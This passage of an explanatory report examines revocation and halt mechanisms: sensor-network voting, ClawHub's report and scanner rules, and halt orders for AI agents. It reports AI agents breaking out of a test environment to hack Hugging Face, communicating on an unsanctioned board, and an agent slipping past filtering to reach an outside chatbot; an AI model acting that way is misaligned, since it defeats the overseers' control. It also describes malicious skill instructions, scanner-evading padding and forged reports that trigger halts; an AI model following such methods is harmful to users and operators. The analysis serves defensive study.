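| A device runs as several copies in different places | Conflicting location reports, each with the device's signature | Any device |
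| A device sends one neighbour false information | A code made with a key that only those two devices share | That neighbour |
| A device fails to pass on messages | A neighbour's report | Nobody else |

The code in the second row is proof only for the neighbour, which can rule itself out as the author. A third device can't determine which of the two holders of the shared key produced it. Deliberate dropping of messages is even harder to prove, because radio messages also disappear through interference or a flat battery.

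Most accusations in the earlier cases resemble the last row. No calculation can show why a father photographed his son or whether a protester agreed to appear in a video. Likewise, an accuser could prove that an AI agent's credential had leaked but not that the agent had meant to cause harm.

### Voting a device out

Sensor networks must handle such accusations with little human help. They consist of many cheap, battery-powered devices that take measurements over a wide area, such as a battlefield. An enemy can capture a device, copy its keys and use the device to send false data. Neighbouring devices may detect misbehaviour that a distant base station misses.

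*On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks* (Chan, Gligor and colleagues, 2005) describes a scheme in which a device's neighbours vote on whether to revoke its keys. If at least k neighbours accuse the device, every other device in the network deletes the keys it shares with it, and the accused device can no longer communicate securely with anyone.

Each vote is a point on a secret curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial curve of degree k − 1. Before deployment, the network's owner chooses a random curve of this degree for each device and gives every potential accuser one point on it. An accuser votes by broadcasting its point. Once k points are public, the neighbours can work out the curve and broadcast a short code derived from it, which the other devices can verify. Nobody can produce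 that code with fewer than k points.

This proves that k devices voted, but not that their votes were honest. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the result looks exactly the same whether k captured devices vote out an honest one or k honest devices vote out a captured one. They call deliberately voting out an honest device a revocation attack.

Honest mistakes can also add up. In an earlier design, votes against a device never expired. If a device attracted one mistaken vote a month and the threshold was three, it would be removed from the network in about three months. The 2005 version counts only votes cast within the same short session. A platform that never discarded old abuse reports would have the earlier design's problem, and its oldest accounts would be most at risk.

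The 2005 design also penalises accusers. When a vote fails, the neighbours report the failure to the base station, which can remove a device that repeatedly starts failed votes. But an attacker with at least k devices can avoid this penalty by starting only votes that succeed.

### Making the accuser leave too

In 2006, Clulow and Moore proposed replacing the vote with a rule they called "suicide for the common good". A single device can exclude another, but only by giving up its own membership. It broadcasts a signed note naming itself and the accused. The other devices then ignore both, so a captured device can make only one false accusation.

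Consider a network of 1,000 devices in which an attacker controls ten. To keep the comparison simple, suppose any device can accuse any other:

| Rule | Honest accusers needed to exclude an attacker's device | Honest devices the attacker can exclude | Attacker's devices lost in doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote with k = 5 | 5 | All 990 | 0 |
| Vote with k = 11 | 11 | None without an honest device's mistaken vote | 0 |
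| "Suicide" | 1, which also leaves | 10 | 10 |

More generally, if the attacker controls m devices, a vote gives complete protection while m is below k and none once m reaches k. Under the "suicide" rule, the attacker can exclude at most m honest devices. With four captured devices, a vote with k = 5 would therefore be safer, because the attacker could exclude no honest devices instead of up to four. With ten, the vote would be far more dangerous, because the attacker could exclude any number of honest devices instead of at most ten.

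The attacker has fewer options in a real sensor network, because devices can vote only against their neighbours. Chan and colleagues prove a limit for this case. If each of the ten captured devices has 20 neighbours, together they have at most 200 usable votes. At five votes per target, they can exclude no more than 40 honest devices, which is still four times the limit under the "suicide" rule.

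Raising k above the number of captured devices seems an obvious defence, but it delays the removal of real attackers. Suppose a captured device has n honest neighbours, and each takes T hours on average to notice its misbehaviour, independently and at a constant rate. The average wait for k accusations is

T × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

If each of 20 neighbours takes an average of 20 hours to make an accusation, the first accusation comes after one hour on average, the fifth after about 5.6 hours and the eleventh after about 15.4. The "suicide" rule acts on the first accusation. A careful attacker can keep a vote from reaching its threshold by misbehaving in front of too few neighbours, so a threshold of 11 lets a captured device cheat ten of them indefinitely.

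### The price of an honest mistake

The "suicide" rule limits the damage from lies but increases the damage from honest errors. Each mistaken accusation removes two harmless devices, the accuser and the accused. If each of the 990 honest devices made one such mistake every ten years on average, about 180 of them would be removed within a year. Under a vote with k = 5, a mistaken accusation would do no harm unless four other devices made the same mistake in the same session.

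*New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) suggests ways to make accusers more cautious. A device could add up its suspicions and act only when the total exceeded a limit. With a limit of 1, for instance, it would act after two incidents that it thought were each 70% likely to be malicious, because they total 1.4. This would reduce hasty accusations but bring back some of the delay that the rule avoids.

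The rule also assumes that all devices are about equally valuable. Moore and colleagues warn that an attacker could sacrifice less valuable devices to remove important ones, such as those connecting two parts of the network. Removing ten well-chosen devices could do far more harm than removing ten random ones. Clulow and Moore suggest that the number of accusers who must leave could depend on the value of the target.

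An attacker might also have a captured device misbehave openly so that several honest devices sacrifice themselves to remove it. The 2007 design counters this by accepting only the earliest accusation, but that works only if the devices can communicate with one another. If the attacker splits the network into three parts, one captured device can get one honest device excluded in each part, so ten captured devices can exclude 30 honest ones. The network could restore the extra accusers after reconnecting, but it would have to keep records to do so.

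Finally, an honest device has to give up its own place in the network to remove a bad one. This is reasonable when one army or company owns all the devices and cares only about the network as a whole. It is much less reasonable for people on a social network. Someone like Jasmine Ault would hardly give up a 20-year-old Facebook account to get rid of one scammer.

### Renewal instead of accusation

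Moore and colleagues also propose reversing the vote with a "reelection" scheme, in which a device can stay only if enough neighbours approve it at regular intervals. This protects honest devices better but makes groups of attackers harder to remove. Suppose a device has 20 neighbours and needs five approvals. To exclude an honest device, an attacker would need 16 of its neighbours to refuse, so ten captured devices would not be enough. But those ten could approve one another and stay in the network indefinitely.

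In a simpler version, each device broadcasts a list of neighbours it trusts, and the others decide for themselves how much support a neighbour needs to stay connected to them. A cautious device might drop a neighbour as soon as one other device did, while a more tolerant one might keep communicating with it. A false accusation would cut some of the target's connections but not necessarily all.

Anix, a 2025 design for posting messages during internet blackouts, also lets individuals exclude people without a vote. As Lantern summarises it, a user can switch to a new identity and tell only the contacts they want to keep. This excludes someone from the user's circle without requiring the rest of the network to judge an accusation. For a compromised identity, Anix has a stronger measure, a signed notice to all contacts to reject that identity and any later ones derived from it.

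Web certificates are moving towards frequent renewal too. The CA/Browser Forum cut their maximum lifetime to 200 days in March 2026 and will cut it to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Its rules do not require authorities to revoke the shortest-lived certificates. If a certificate lasts only a few days, a thief soon loses the use of it even if nobody notices the theft. But the owner depends on the authority more often, and a wrongly refused renewal can take a site down just as a wrongful revocation can.

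### When identities are cheap

All of these limits assume that an attacker can't easily create new identities. Both Chan and colleagues and Moore and colleagues leave this problem to other defences, such as a cost of entry or a way to detect duplicates. But Moore showed in separate work that, in the key system for which Chan and colleagues designed their vote, captured devices could combine their keys to create many false identities.

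Voting better protects a single targeted device, while the "suicide" rule better protects against a mass attack. Suppose an identity costs $50. To exclude one honest device, an attacker pays $250 for five identities under the vote but only $50 under the "suicide" rule. To exclude all 990, the attacker still pays $250 under the vote, because the same five identities can accuse every device, but $49,500 under the "suicide" rule.

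If identities cost ten cents each, neither voting nor "suicide" offers much protection. An attacker can buy five voters for 50 cents, or exclude all 990 devices by "suicide" for $99. Raising k to 100 would increase the cost of a successful vote to only $10, but an honest group would then need 100 members to remove a real attacker. Where identities are free, as accounts are on many online services, the attacker pays nothing under either rule.

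A refundable deposit could make false accusations expensive without making honest accusers leave. Each accuser would put down $50 and lose it only if the accusation turned out to be false. But someone trustworthy would have to judge the accusations, and sensor networks use voting because they have nobody nearby to do that. An online service has staff who could judge them, though the deposit might also deter honest people who can't spare $50.

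## Reports and automatic bans in a registry of agent skills: ClawHub

ClawHub is a public registry of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give new abilities to OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, according to ClawHub's documentation, four user reports were enough to hide a skill automatically. By November the documentation no longer gave a number, but it allowed ClawHub to ban some publishers automatically after a warning.

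### What hiding and banning do

A skill's main file is a page of instructions in ordinary language. When a task seems to call for the skill, the agent reads the page and follows it, using the access it already has to the user's files and accounts. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of ClawHub's skills included code files at the end of May 2026. A skill without code can still do damage if it contains harmful instructions.

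When ClawHub hides a skill, nobody new can install it. A ban hides all of a publisher's skills, deletes the publisher's comments and revokes the access tokens that the publisher's programs use to log in to ClawHub. This description of bans comes from instructions for ClawHub's staff, written as a skill for their own AI agents and reproduced in Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*.

Neither measure removes copies that people have already installed. The installer saves each skill in a folder on the user's computer, and the agent loads it from there in its next session (OpenClaw, 2026). If ClawHub hides a harmless skill, its existing users can therefore keep using it, unlike Railway's customers. But the publisher loses new users, and a company that installs the skill on every new machine will have problems immediately.

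Malicious copies keep working too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills that set up a recurring job on the victim's computer. The job stayed in contact with the attackers after the skill was gone.

### Hiding a skill with four reports

OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), dated 2 February, set out the early reporting rule. Any signed-in user could report a skill but had to give a reason. Each user could have up to 20 active reports. More than three unique reports hid a skill automatically. Moderators could restore hidden skills and ban people who abused the report feature.

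"More than three" reports means that four were enough to hide a skill. Four accounts could file 80 reports, enough to hide 20 skills at once, and every four more accounts could hide another 20. Around that time, the security company Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills, all of which 572 accounts could have hidden.

The cap of 20 reports would have slowed an attack on the whole registry, but it did not protect an individual publisher from a rival with four accounts. ClawHub required a publisher's GitHub account to be at least a week old, though its documentation mentioned no minimum age for the accounts of people who filed reports.

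A fixed threshold also exposes popular skills to honest mistakes. Suppose one user in 1,000 wrongly reports a skill, and the reports stay active until a moderator deals with them. A skill with 100 users has about a four-in-a-million chance of getting at least four mistaken reports. One with 10,000 users would get ten on average, and has a 99% chance of getting at least four.

There was still a good case for acting on very few reports. Koi found that 341 of the 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious, which is a very high base rate. Hiding a skill for a short time also does little harm. Suppose a day's wait does one unit of harm to each would-be user, and installing a skill that steals passwords does 100. By the W / (W + H) rule, a one-day hold is justified once the probability that the skill is malicious exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. The number of would-be users doesn't matter because it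 multiplies both harms equally.

Under those invented costs, ClawHub would have been right to hold every new skill for a day, whether or not anyone had reported it. By May it was doing something similar, keeping new uploads pending until a language model had reviewed them.

The February rule set no deadline for a moderator to review a hidden skill, and it did not say whether another four reports could hide a skill that a moderator had restored. An attacker might have been able to keep a skill hidden for weeks by reporting it again each time it was restored.

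There appears to be no public record of a coordinated false-reporting campaign on ClawHub. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because a publisher whose skill disappeared could not easily tell whether the reports came from four worried users or one person with four accounts.

### From a report threshold to automatic bans

The published rules changed several times during 2026:

| Date of the documentation | Rule |
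|---|---|
| 2 February | More than three unique reports hide a skill |
| 8 May | No number of reports, and owners can ask for a new scan |
| May | One "malicious" result from the static scanner hides all the publisher's skills |
| 25 June | Severe abuse can lead to a ban, with no mention of automatic bans |
| July | The static scanner's findings do not block installation by themselves |
| 25 November | Some bans follow automatically after a warning and a deadline |

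The 8 May version of OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* no longer gave the number of reports. Automatic bans were added to the documentation after 25 June, when it still did not mention them. The documentation gives no reason for either change.

ClawHub most likely dropped the number because it had found other ways to catch bad skills. After the malicious campaigns of early February, it began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus engines and similar tools, and with its own system, ClawScan, so it no longer had to wait for users to complain. The staff instructions describe moderators confirming a report and then choosing to hide the skill, which suggests that people now make this decision, though an undocumented threshold may still exist in the software.

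Under the May rule, ClawHub acted on a single scan result instead of four reports. If the static scanner, which searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, classified one skill as malicious, ClawHub hid everything its publisher had made. According to OpenClaw, the publisher's future skills would also start out hidden. As when a provider suspends a whole company over one employee, a single false alarm could hide all of a publisher's work. The documentation showed administrators how to lift such a hold, with the sample explanation "False positive from security tool scanning". Security tools are prone to being misclassified because they often contain the patterns they search for.

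OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* sets out the current rules. ClawHub checks "publisher abuse pressure signals" once a day. If a publisher's signals reach the threshold for a potential ban, ClawHub can automatically send a warning with a deadline. If the publisher is still over the threshold at the next eligible scan after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. Weaker signals do not lead to automatic action.

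The rules do not define the signals, the threshold or the length of the deadline. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids publishers from flooding the registry with near-identical skills or inflating their downloads and stars, and it says ClawHub may use statistical signals and user reports to find abuse. It also says that a signal "does not prove abuse by itself", and that obvious abusers may get no warning.

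A warning is an improvement on the suspensions of Mark and Railway, who first learned of the problem when their services stopped working. The second scan adds much less protection than it seems to, because a publisher's 300 genuine skills that look alike will still look alike after the deadline, and the same software will probably produce the same result. The publisher needs to know what to change, or needs a person at ClawHub to read an explanation. The rules include no provision for pausing the deadline when a publisher replies to the warning.

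An attacker might also be able to produce the signals. Anyone can download a rival's skill thousands of times or give it stars from fake accounts. If ClawHub's score counts suspicious downloads against the publisher, the rival could receive a warning about activity they did not cause and cannot stop. There is no evidence that this has happened, and ClawHub has good reason not to reveal exactly what it counts. It could reduce the risk by basing automatic bans only on signals that publishers control, such as the content of their skills.

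### Undoing a ban

ClawHub was probably banning some publishers automatically before its documentation mentioned automatic bans. A software review from May 2026 refers to recent work on "autoban remediation", and the staff instructions include a command called "remediate-autobans". Staff evidently needed a way to revisit automatic bans in bulk, but neither source gives the number of wrongful bans.

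When an administrator lifts a ban, ClawHub restores the skills it had hidden but not the publisher's access tokens. This makes sense if someone used a stolen token to publish malware, but a publisher banned by mistake has to create new tokens and update every program that used the old ones.

Restoring the skills can also go wrong, because ClawHub does it in a series of background steps. *fix* (vyctorbrzezowski, 2026), a code proposal from May, showed that these steps could keep running after ClawHub had banned the publisher again, which would bring the skills back despite the new ban. The proposed correction made each step check for a new ban first.

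An automated reviewer then found a problem with the correction. ClawHub marks hidden skills with the time of the ban, and lifting the ban restores only skills with the matching time. After a second ban, some older skills could keep the first ban's time, so they would stay hidden even after an administrator cleared the publisher. Nobody in the discussion mentioned a real publisher who had lost skills this way, but a similar fault did keep Discord's users banned.

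### What disagreement between scanners means

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the three kinds of scanner that feed into ClawScan's verdicts. They used the latest public version of each of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026 and counted a skill as flagged if a scanner had rated it suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
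|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and web addresses with a bad reputation | 5,225 | 7.75% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 6.57% |
| SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA | Risky instructions and excessive powers | 32,856 | 48.71% |

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. For any two of them, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

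These figures overstate how much the scanners disagreed, because SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry. Even if it had flagged all 4,434 skills that static analysis flagged, the overlap between the two would have been only 13.5%, not far above the actual 10.4%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of those skills, compared with 49% of all skills. Of the skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 91%.

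The rate at which scanners disagree does not measure their false positive rate. Suppose that, of 100 skills, ten contain malware and ten others contain deceptive instructions. If one scanner flags only the malware and another flags only the deceptive instructions, they never flag the same skill, but neither has flagged a harmless one. Two scanners that flag only the same 20 harmless security tools would agree completely, even though all their flags would be false positives.

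SkillSpector's developers intend many of its flags as advice about what a skill could do if something went wrong, not as accusations. One skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files received the highest risk score, 100, because it uses the user's existing login. Koc and colleagues considered it clean, since it is open about what it does. ClawScan gave a clean verdict to 13,633 of the skills that SkillSpector flagged. If ClawHub had hidden every flagged skill, it would have produced thousands of false positives.

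The study cannot establish an error rate for the flags because it has no reliable record of which skills are abusive. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan judged 150 malicious and another 3,228 suspicious. Measured against ClawScan's verdicts, VirusTotal's precision was 2.9% if only the malicious skills count as abusive and 65% if the suspicious ones count too.

Neither figure is reliable, because ClawScan's verdict comes from a language model that also sees the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver standard" and propose having people judge a sample that concentrates on disputed skills. This would show which scanner to trust when they disagree. Estimating how often ClawHub wrongly hides skills would also require a random sample of the hidden ones.

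Among the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector had no result for 192 of these skills and flagged all 14 of the others, so its low rate does not show that it examined malware and missed it. Koc and colleagues take the difference between the two rates as evidence that the tools detect different dangers. This is plausible given how the tools work, but the missing results make the difference weaker evidence than it first seems.

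### Two disputed flags

The publisher of the clawsy skill, iret77, complained in *False positive* that ClawHub had labelled version 0.9.35 suspicious even though it contained only two text files. The publisher believed that ClawHub was reacting to scripts in an earlier version. If so, the skill was still labelled suspicious after the publisher had fixed the problem.

The complaint is one-sided, and the skill's previous version shows why text files can deserve a warning. iret77 had also described that version, 0.9.34, as documentation with no executable code, but its instructions told users to download a script from the internet and run it immediately. ClawHub's current rules forbid this unless people can readily review the script. Moving the script out of the package also let the publisher change it after ClawHub had checked the skill. The flag on 0.9.34 was therefore reasonable, whether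 or not the complaint about 0.9.35 is right.

In the other case, an OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku television devices, and ClawHub labelled it suspicious. The skill was genuine, but it included ways to send commands through the messaging app Telegram and through a channel on the user's own computer, without clearly explaining them or limiting who could use them. The warning was useful to anyone thinking of installing the skill but would have been a poor reason to ban the maintainer. A single scale from clean to malicious makes it easy to confuse a careless publisher with a criminal one.

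### The malicious skills that ClawHub missed

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, after VirusTotal and ClawScan had come into use, and found five malicious skills that people could still install. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

Two of the five skills claimed to help with TradingView, a service for financial traders. They sent the agent to a web page with a command to run. The command installed software that steals information from Apple computers. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and returned no verdict on the other, although more than 300 skills in the February campaigns had used the same trick.

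A third skill, omnicogg, hid its malicious command at the top of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal reported the skill as clean. ClawHub could counter this with little effort by treating any file a scanner skips as unchecked and holding it until someone reviews it.

The other two contained little for an antivirus engine to find. One, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to recommend about 60 products through the publisher's paid referral links. The other, letssendit, had users' agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for a scheme to push up the price of a new token.

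Unit 42 did not say how many skills it had examined, so we can't estimate from five skills what share of malware ClawHub missed. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such skills. The individual cases are still alarming, because installing a password stealer once can do far more harm than waiting a day for a harmless skill.

They also show how user reports can help. Someone who noticed that money-radar always recommended the same links could have recognised the problem without a scanner. The security company JFrog had publicly exposed omnicogg in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. If the February rule was still in force in March, four readers of JFrog's findings could have had the skill hidden that day by reporting it.

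ClawHub could keep that speed without letting attackers hide a skill permanently. Four reports could hide a skill for one day, and it would then return unless a moderator had confirmed the problem. Once a moderator had cleared a version, further reports about the same issue would not hide it again. A new version would lose this protection, because the publisher could have added something harmful. The protection would also have to exclude skills like money-radar, which fetched its list of links from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change what it recommended without releasing a new version.

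## How orders to halt AI agents could misfire or be abused

When ClawHub hides a skill, agents that have already installed it can keep using it. Stopping the agents themselves requires a halt order, an instruction that stops an AI agent or makes other systems refuse to deal with it. OpenAI can stop its research models within 35 seconds of a halt order, and two members of the US Congress want the government to be able to order shutdowns. A mistaken halt can leave payments and data transfers half finished, and an attacker might try to provoke one to cause that disruption.

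### Four places to stop an agent

A halt order can target an agent's running program, its access to the model, its credentials, or its entry in a registry that other agents check before dealing with it.

The most direct way to halt an agent is to freeze its program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentry, a design by the chipmaker NVIDIA that monitors agents from separate hardware. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds.

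OpenAI cuts off access to the model instead. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system of that name tracks every job in which the company's researchers run a model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring software examines the model's reasoning and actions and sends the job's identification number to Control Room if it finds a serious problem. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

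OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, puts the maximum delay after a halt order at 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly reuses recent permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. Training jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

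Blycha and colleagues propose halting agents by revoking their credentials. In their system, a person or company is responsible for each registered agent, and an agent that delegates work gives its helpers credentials derived from its own. Revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, so nobody has to find and stop each helper separately. The system notifies the companies that deal with the agent, and their software then refuses it. A company that misses the notice may keep accepting the credential until it expires.

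A registry can isolate an agent by refusing to connect it with others. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies a registry design called SAGA, in which an agent must get another agent's details and a one-time key from the registry before contacting it. The two agents then use the key to set up an access token, which works for a limited time and a limited number of requests.

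None of these methods stops everything at once:

| Halt point | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Running program | The agent's own computing | Requests it has already sent to other companies |
| Model access | New decisions | Actions the program is already carrying out |
| Credential | Access to services that check it | The agent's own computing, and its use of services that have not received the news |
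| Registry entry | New contacts with other agents | Existing contacts, until their tokens expire |

A model provider can stop only the copies it controls. An agent that uses a freely available model on its owner's computer would keep running, although companies could still refuse its credentials.

### Who can give the order

In the system that Blycha and colleagues propose, the person responsible for an agent, or an authority whose decisions bind that person, can order its credential revoked. Software can also revoke the credential automatically, for instance when a contract ends or the agent copies itself without registering the copy. The parties can agree in advance on a notice period and time to fix a breach.

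The US government may gain a similar power. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

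TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that a halt order could follow either a loss of control or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The second condition is fairly easy to check, but the first is much looser. The bill defines a loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, according to *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). Agents often do things their developers did not intend, so whether the first condition is met depends largely on who decides that an action was risky.

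A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave the kill switch with AI companies, but another senator blocked it in September (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). A company knows its own systems better than a government department does, but it loses money by stopping them. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

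Governments can already cut off access to a model by means other than a halt order. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An order against a model affects every agent that depends on it, regardless of what each agent has done.

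Some halts need no order. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. If such a system failed 0.1% of the time, everything it controls would stop for nearly nine hours a year. An attacker who disabled it would also stop every job it covers. But if the software kept accepting requests during a failure, a dangerous agent could escape control by disabling the system. OpenAI's choice is sensible for research on its most capable models, where a false halt mostly harms the company itself. It would be harder to justify for agents that run a hospital's appointments.

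### Sixteen agents stopped by mistake

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a coordinating agent gives subtasks to specialised agents that share short-term memory. Suppose an online furniture shop has one coordinator, three sub-agents and four workers under each sub-agent, 16 agents in all. One sub-agent's team pays suppliers, another moves customer records to a new database, and the third answers customers' questions. Each sub-agent's credentials derive from the coordinator's, and each worker's derive from its sub-agent's.

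Agents are copying customer records in bulk, and a security detector wrongly flags this as theft. The authority that manages the agents' credentials revokes the coordinator's. This invalidates all 16 credentials, although only five of the agents were working on the records.

At that moment, one worker is paying a supplier $40,000. It has marked the invoice as "pending" and sent the instruction to the bank. It still has to wait for the bank's confirmation and mark the invoice as paid. The bank received a valid instruction before the revocation, so it may well make the payment. When the confirmation arrives, the worker can no longer update the shop's accounts, so the invoice stays "pending".

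The data team is moving 1,000,000 records in 100 batches. Its workers have finished 48 batches and are partway through four more, which leaves 48 untouched. The 40,000 records in the four unfinished batches may be in the old database, the new one or both.

The order can do more damage if it takes effect at different times in different places. Suppose the new database refuses the workers immediately, but the old one gets the order late and accepts their credentials for another ten minutes. In that time, a badly designed worker that deletes each original without checking that its copy arrived could destroy records.

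| Team | State after the halt | What the staff must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | The bank has the instruction, but the invoice says "pending" | Whether the bank paid the supplier |
| Data | Four batches are partly copied | Where each of 40,000 records is, and whether it is complete |
| Customer service | Conversations end without a reply | Whether the agents promised refunds or replacements |

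The shop may also have to honour deals its agents made after the revocation. Blycha and colleagues explain that, under common law, someone who presents an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith without knowing that its authority has ended.

### Why lifting the order does not restore the work

Suppose the authority realises its mistake after 20 minutes and gives the coordinator a new credential. The other 15 agents still hold credentials derived from the old one, so the coordinator has to issue new ones to the three sub-agents, which then have to issue new ones to their workers.

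If the authority had also stopped the programs, the shop would have to restart them. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolation, a restart replaces an agent's old credentials with new ones. If someone has deleted the isolated environment, the frozen agent cannot resume. The agents may also lose any progress they kept only in their shared short-term memory.

Even agents with working credentials and perfect memories would not know what had happened while they were stopped. If the payments worker sees "pending" and sends the instruction again, the supplier may receive $80,000. If it assumes the bank paid, the supplier may receive nothing. Somebody has to ask the bank, which may not answer until the next morning. Customers may also have changed their addresses in the old database after a worker copied them to the new one, so continuing the transfer where it stopped would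 leave the shop with outdated addresses.

A 20-minute halt could therefore cost the shop a day's work, much as Railway's short suspension led to an outage of about eight hours.

### How a wrongful halt could start

The mistake in the example came from a detector. Agents give detectors many chances to make such mistakes because each agent takes so many actions. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000, and each of the 16 agents takes 500 actions a day. Together they take 8,000 actions, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

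1 − 0.99999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7.7%

If every alarm stops the whole group, the shop will have a false halt about every 12 or 13 days. If an alarm stops only the agent that caused it, a false alarm will stop each agent about once every 200 days.

Ordinary maintenance could also set off a false alarm. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's behaviour with a registered profile to detect whether someone has secretly replaced its model. This could expose an attack that the agent's credentials would not reveal. But if an owner upgrades the model and forgets to update the profile, the upgrade might look the same as an attack.

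A wrongful halt could also begin with a false report to an authority acting in good faith. A competitor could send the shop's model provider a forged log that appears to show the shop's agents attacking a website. The provider might be able to check the log against its own records, but a registry that only manages identities might have nothing to check it against. The accuser needs no power over the agents if they can persuade someone who has it, as Hanno Böck persuaded Symantec with a forged key.

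Finally, an attacker could make real abuse look like the agent's work. Ramil and colleagues list impersonation as a threat to agents and assume that attackers can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. An impersonator could misbehave under a name that resembles the shop's, or use a credential stolen from one of its workers. Planted content could also mislead a system that monitors the agent. Researchers have shown that manipulation can make safety filters refuse legitimate requests.

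The danger of malicious halts is an inference from other systems, such as the forged copyright complaints that silenced Kigogo on Twitter, and from researchers' attacks on their own software. Attackers would have similar motives for halting AI agents. A shop whose agents handle payments and customer service could lose a day's business to one successful report, so a competitor or a blackmailer would have reason to target it.

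### When the registry itself is dishonest

Checking reports more carefully doesn't help if the attacker runs the registry. Laws and colleagues examined what an insider or hacker could do if they controlled part of the SAGA registry, and carried out several attacks to show that the danger was real.

A compromised registry can shut out a new user by discarding the registration and sending a forged confirmation. It could also store false registration details. SAGA gives each person only one identity, so a corrupted entry may keep that person out even after someone has repaired the registry.

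The registry can also stop an existing agent without issuing a halt order. Owners have to keep supplying one-time keys and resetting the limits on how often others may contact their agents. If the registry ignores these updates, the agent gradually becomes unreachable. The owner may mistake this for a technical fault or a lack of customers. The registry can also ignore a revocation, which lets a dangerous agent continue after its owner has tried to stop it.

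Laws and colleagues tested several defences and compared the number of common requests that each could handle with the capacity of the ordinary registry:

| Defence | How it works | Share of normal capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Full replication | Several copies of the registry must agree on each operation | About 1% |
| Monitoring | The operator searches network, computer and database logs for misconduct | About 95% |
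| Auditing | Agents' owners send test requests and check the answers | About 85% |

A registry that normally handles 10,000 requests a second would handle only about 100 with full replication. Laws and colleagues therefore also designed a hybrid that reserves full replication for the most sensitive agents. Monitoring and auditing add much less overhead, but they may detect a wrongful halt only after it has done its damage. Owners can do the auditing themselves, without relying on an operator who may be partly at fault.

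These defences are meant to protect against a registry that breaks its own rules. If an honest authority believes a forged report and signs a valid halt order, every copy of the registry will follow the rules and agree to carry it out.

### The case for speed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

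Reviewing such agents one at a time before stopping them would be too slow, since a single reviewer spending five minutes on each would need about 58 hours to get through 700. Stopping only the agent that someone had caught would have achieved little, because the others could have continued with whatever it had shared. A single order that stops a whole group is most useful in cases like this.

A halt can also be delayed when an expected automatic stop does not happen, as in a smaller incident on 20 September. An OpenAI agent found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it offline and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half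 hours after the alert.

If the automatic stop had worked within 35 seconds of the alert, the agent would have had access for about 13 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. The published account attributes none of the delay to protections for innocent agents. Most such protections can take effect after a halt, so they don't have to delay it.

### Holds that lapse unless someone confirms them

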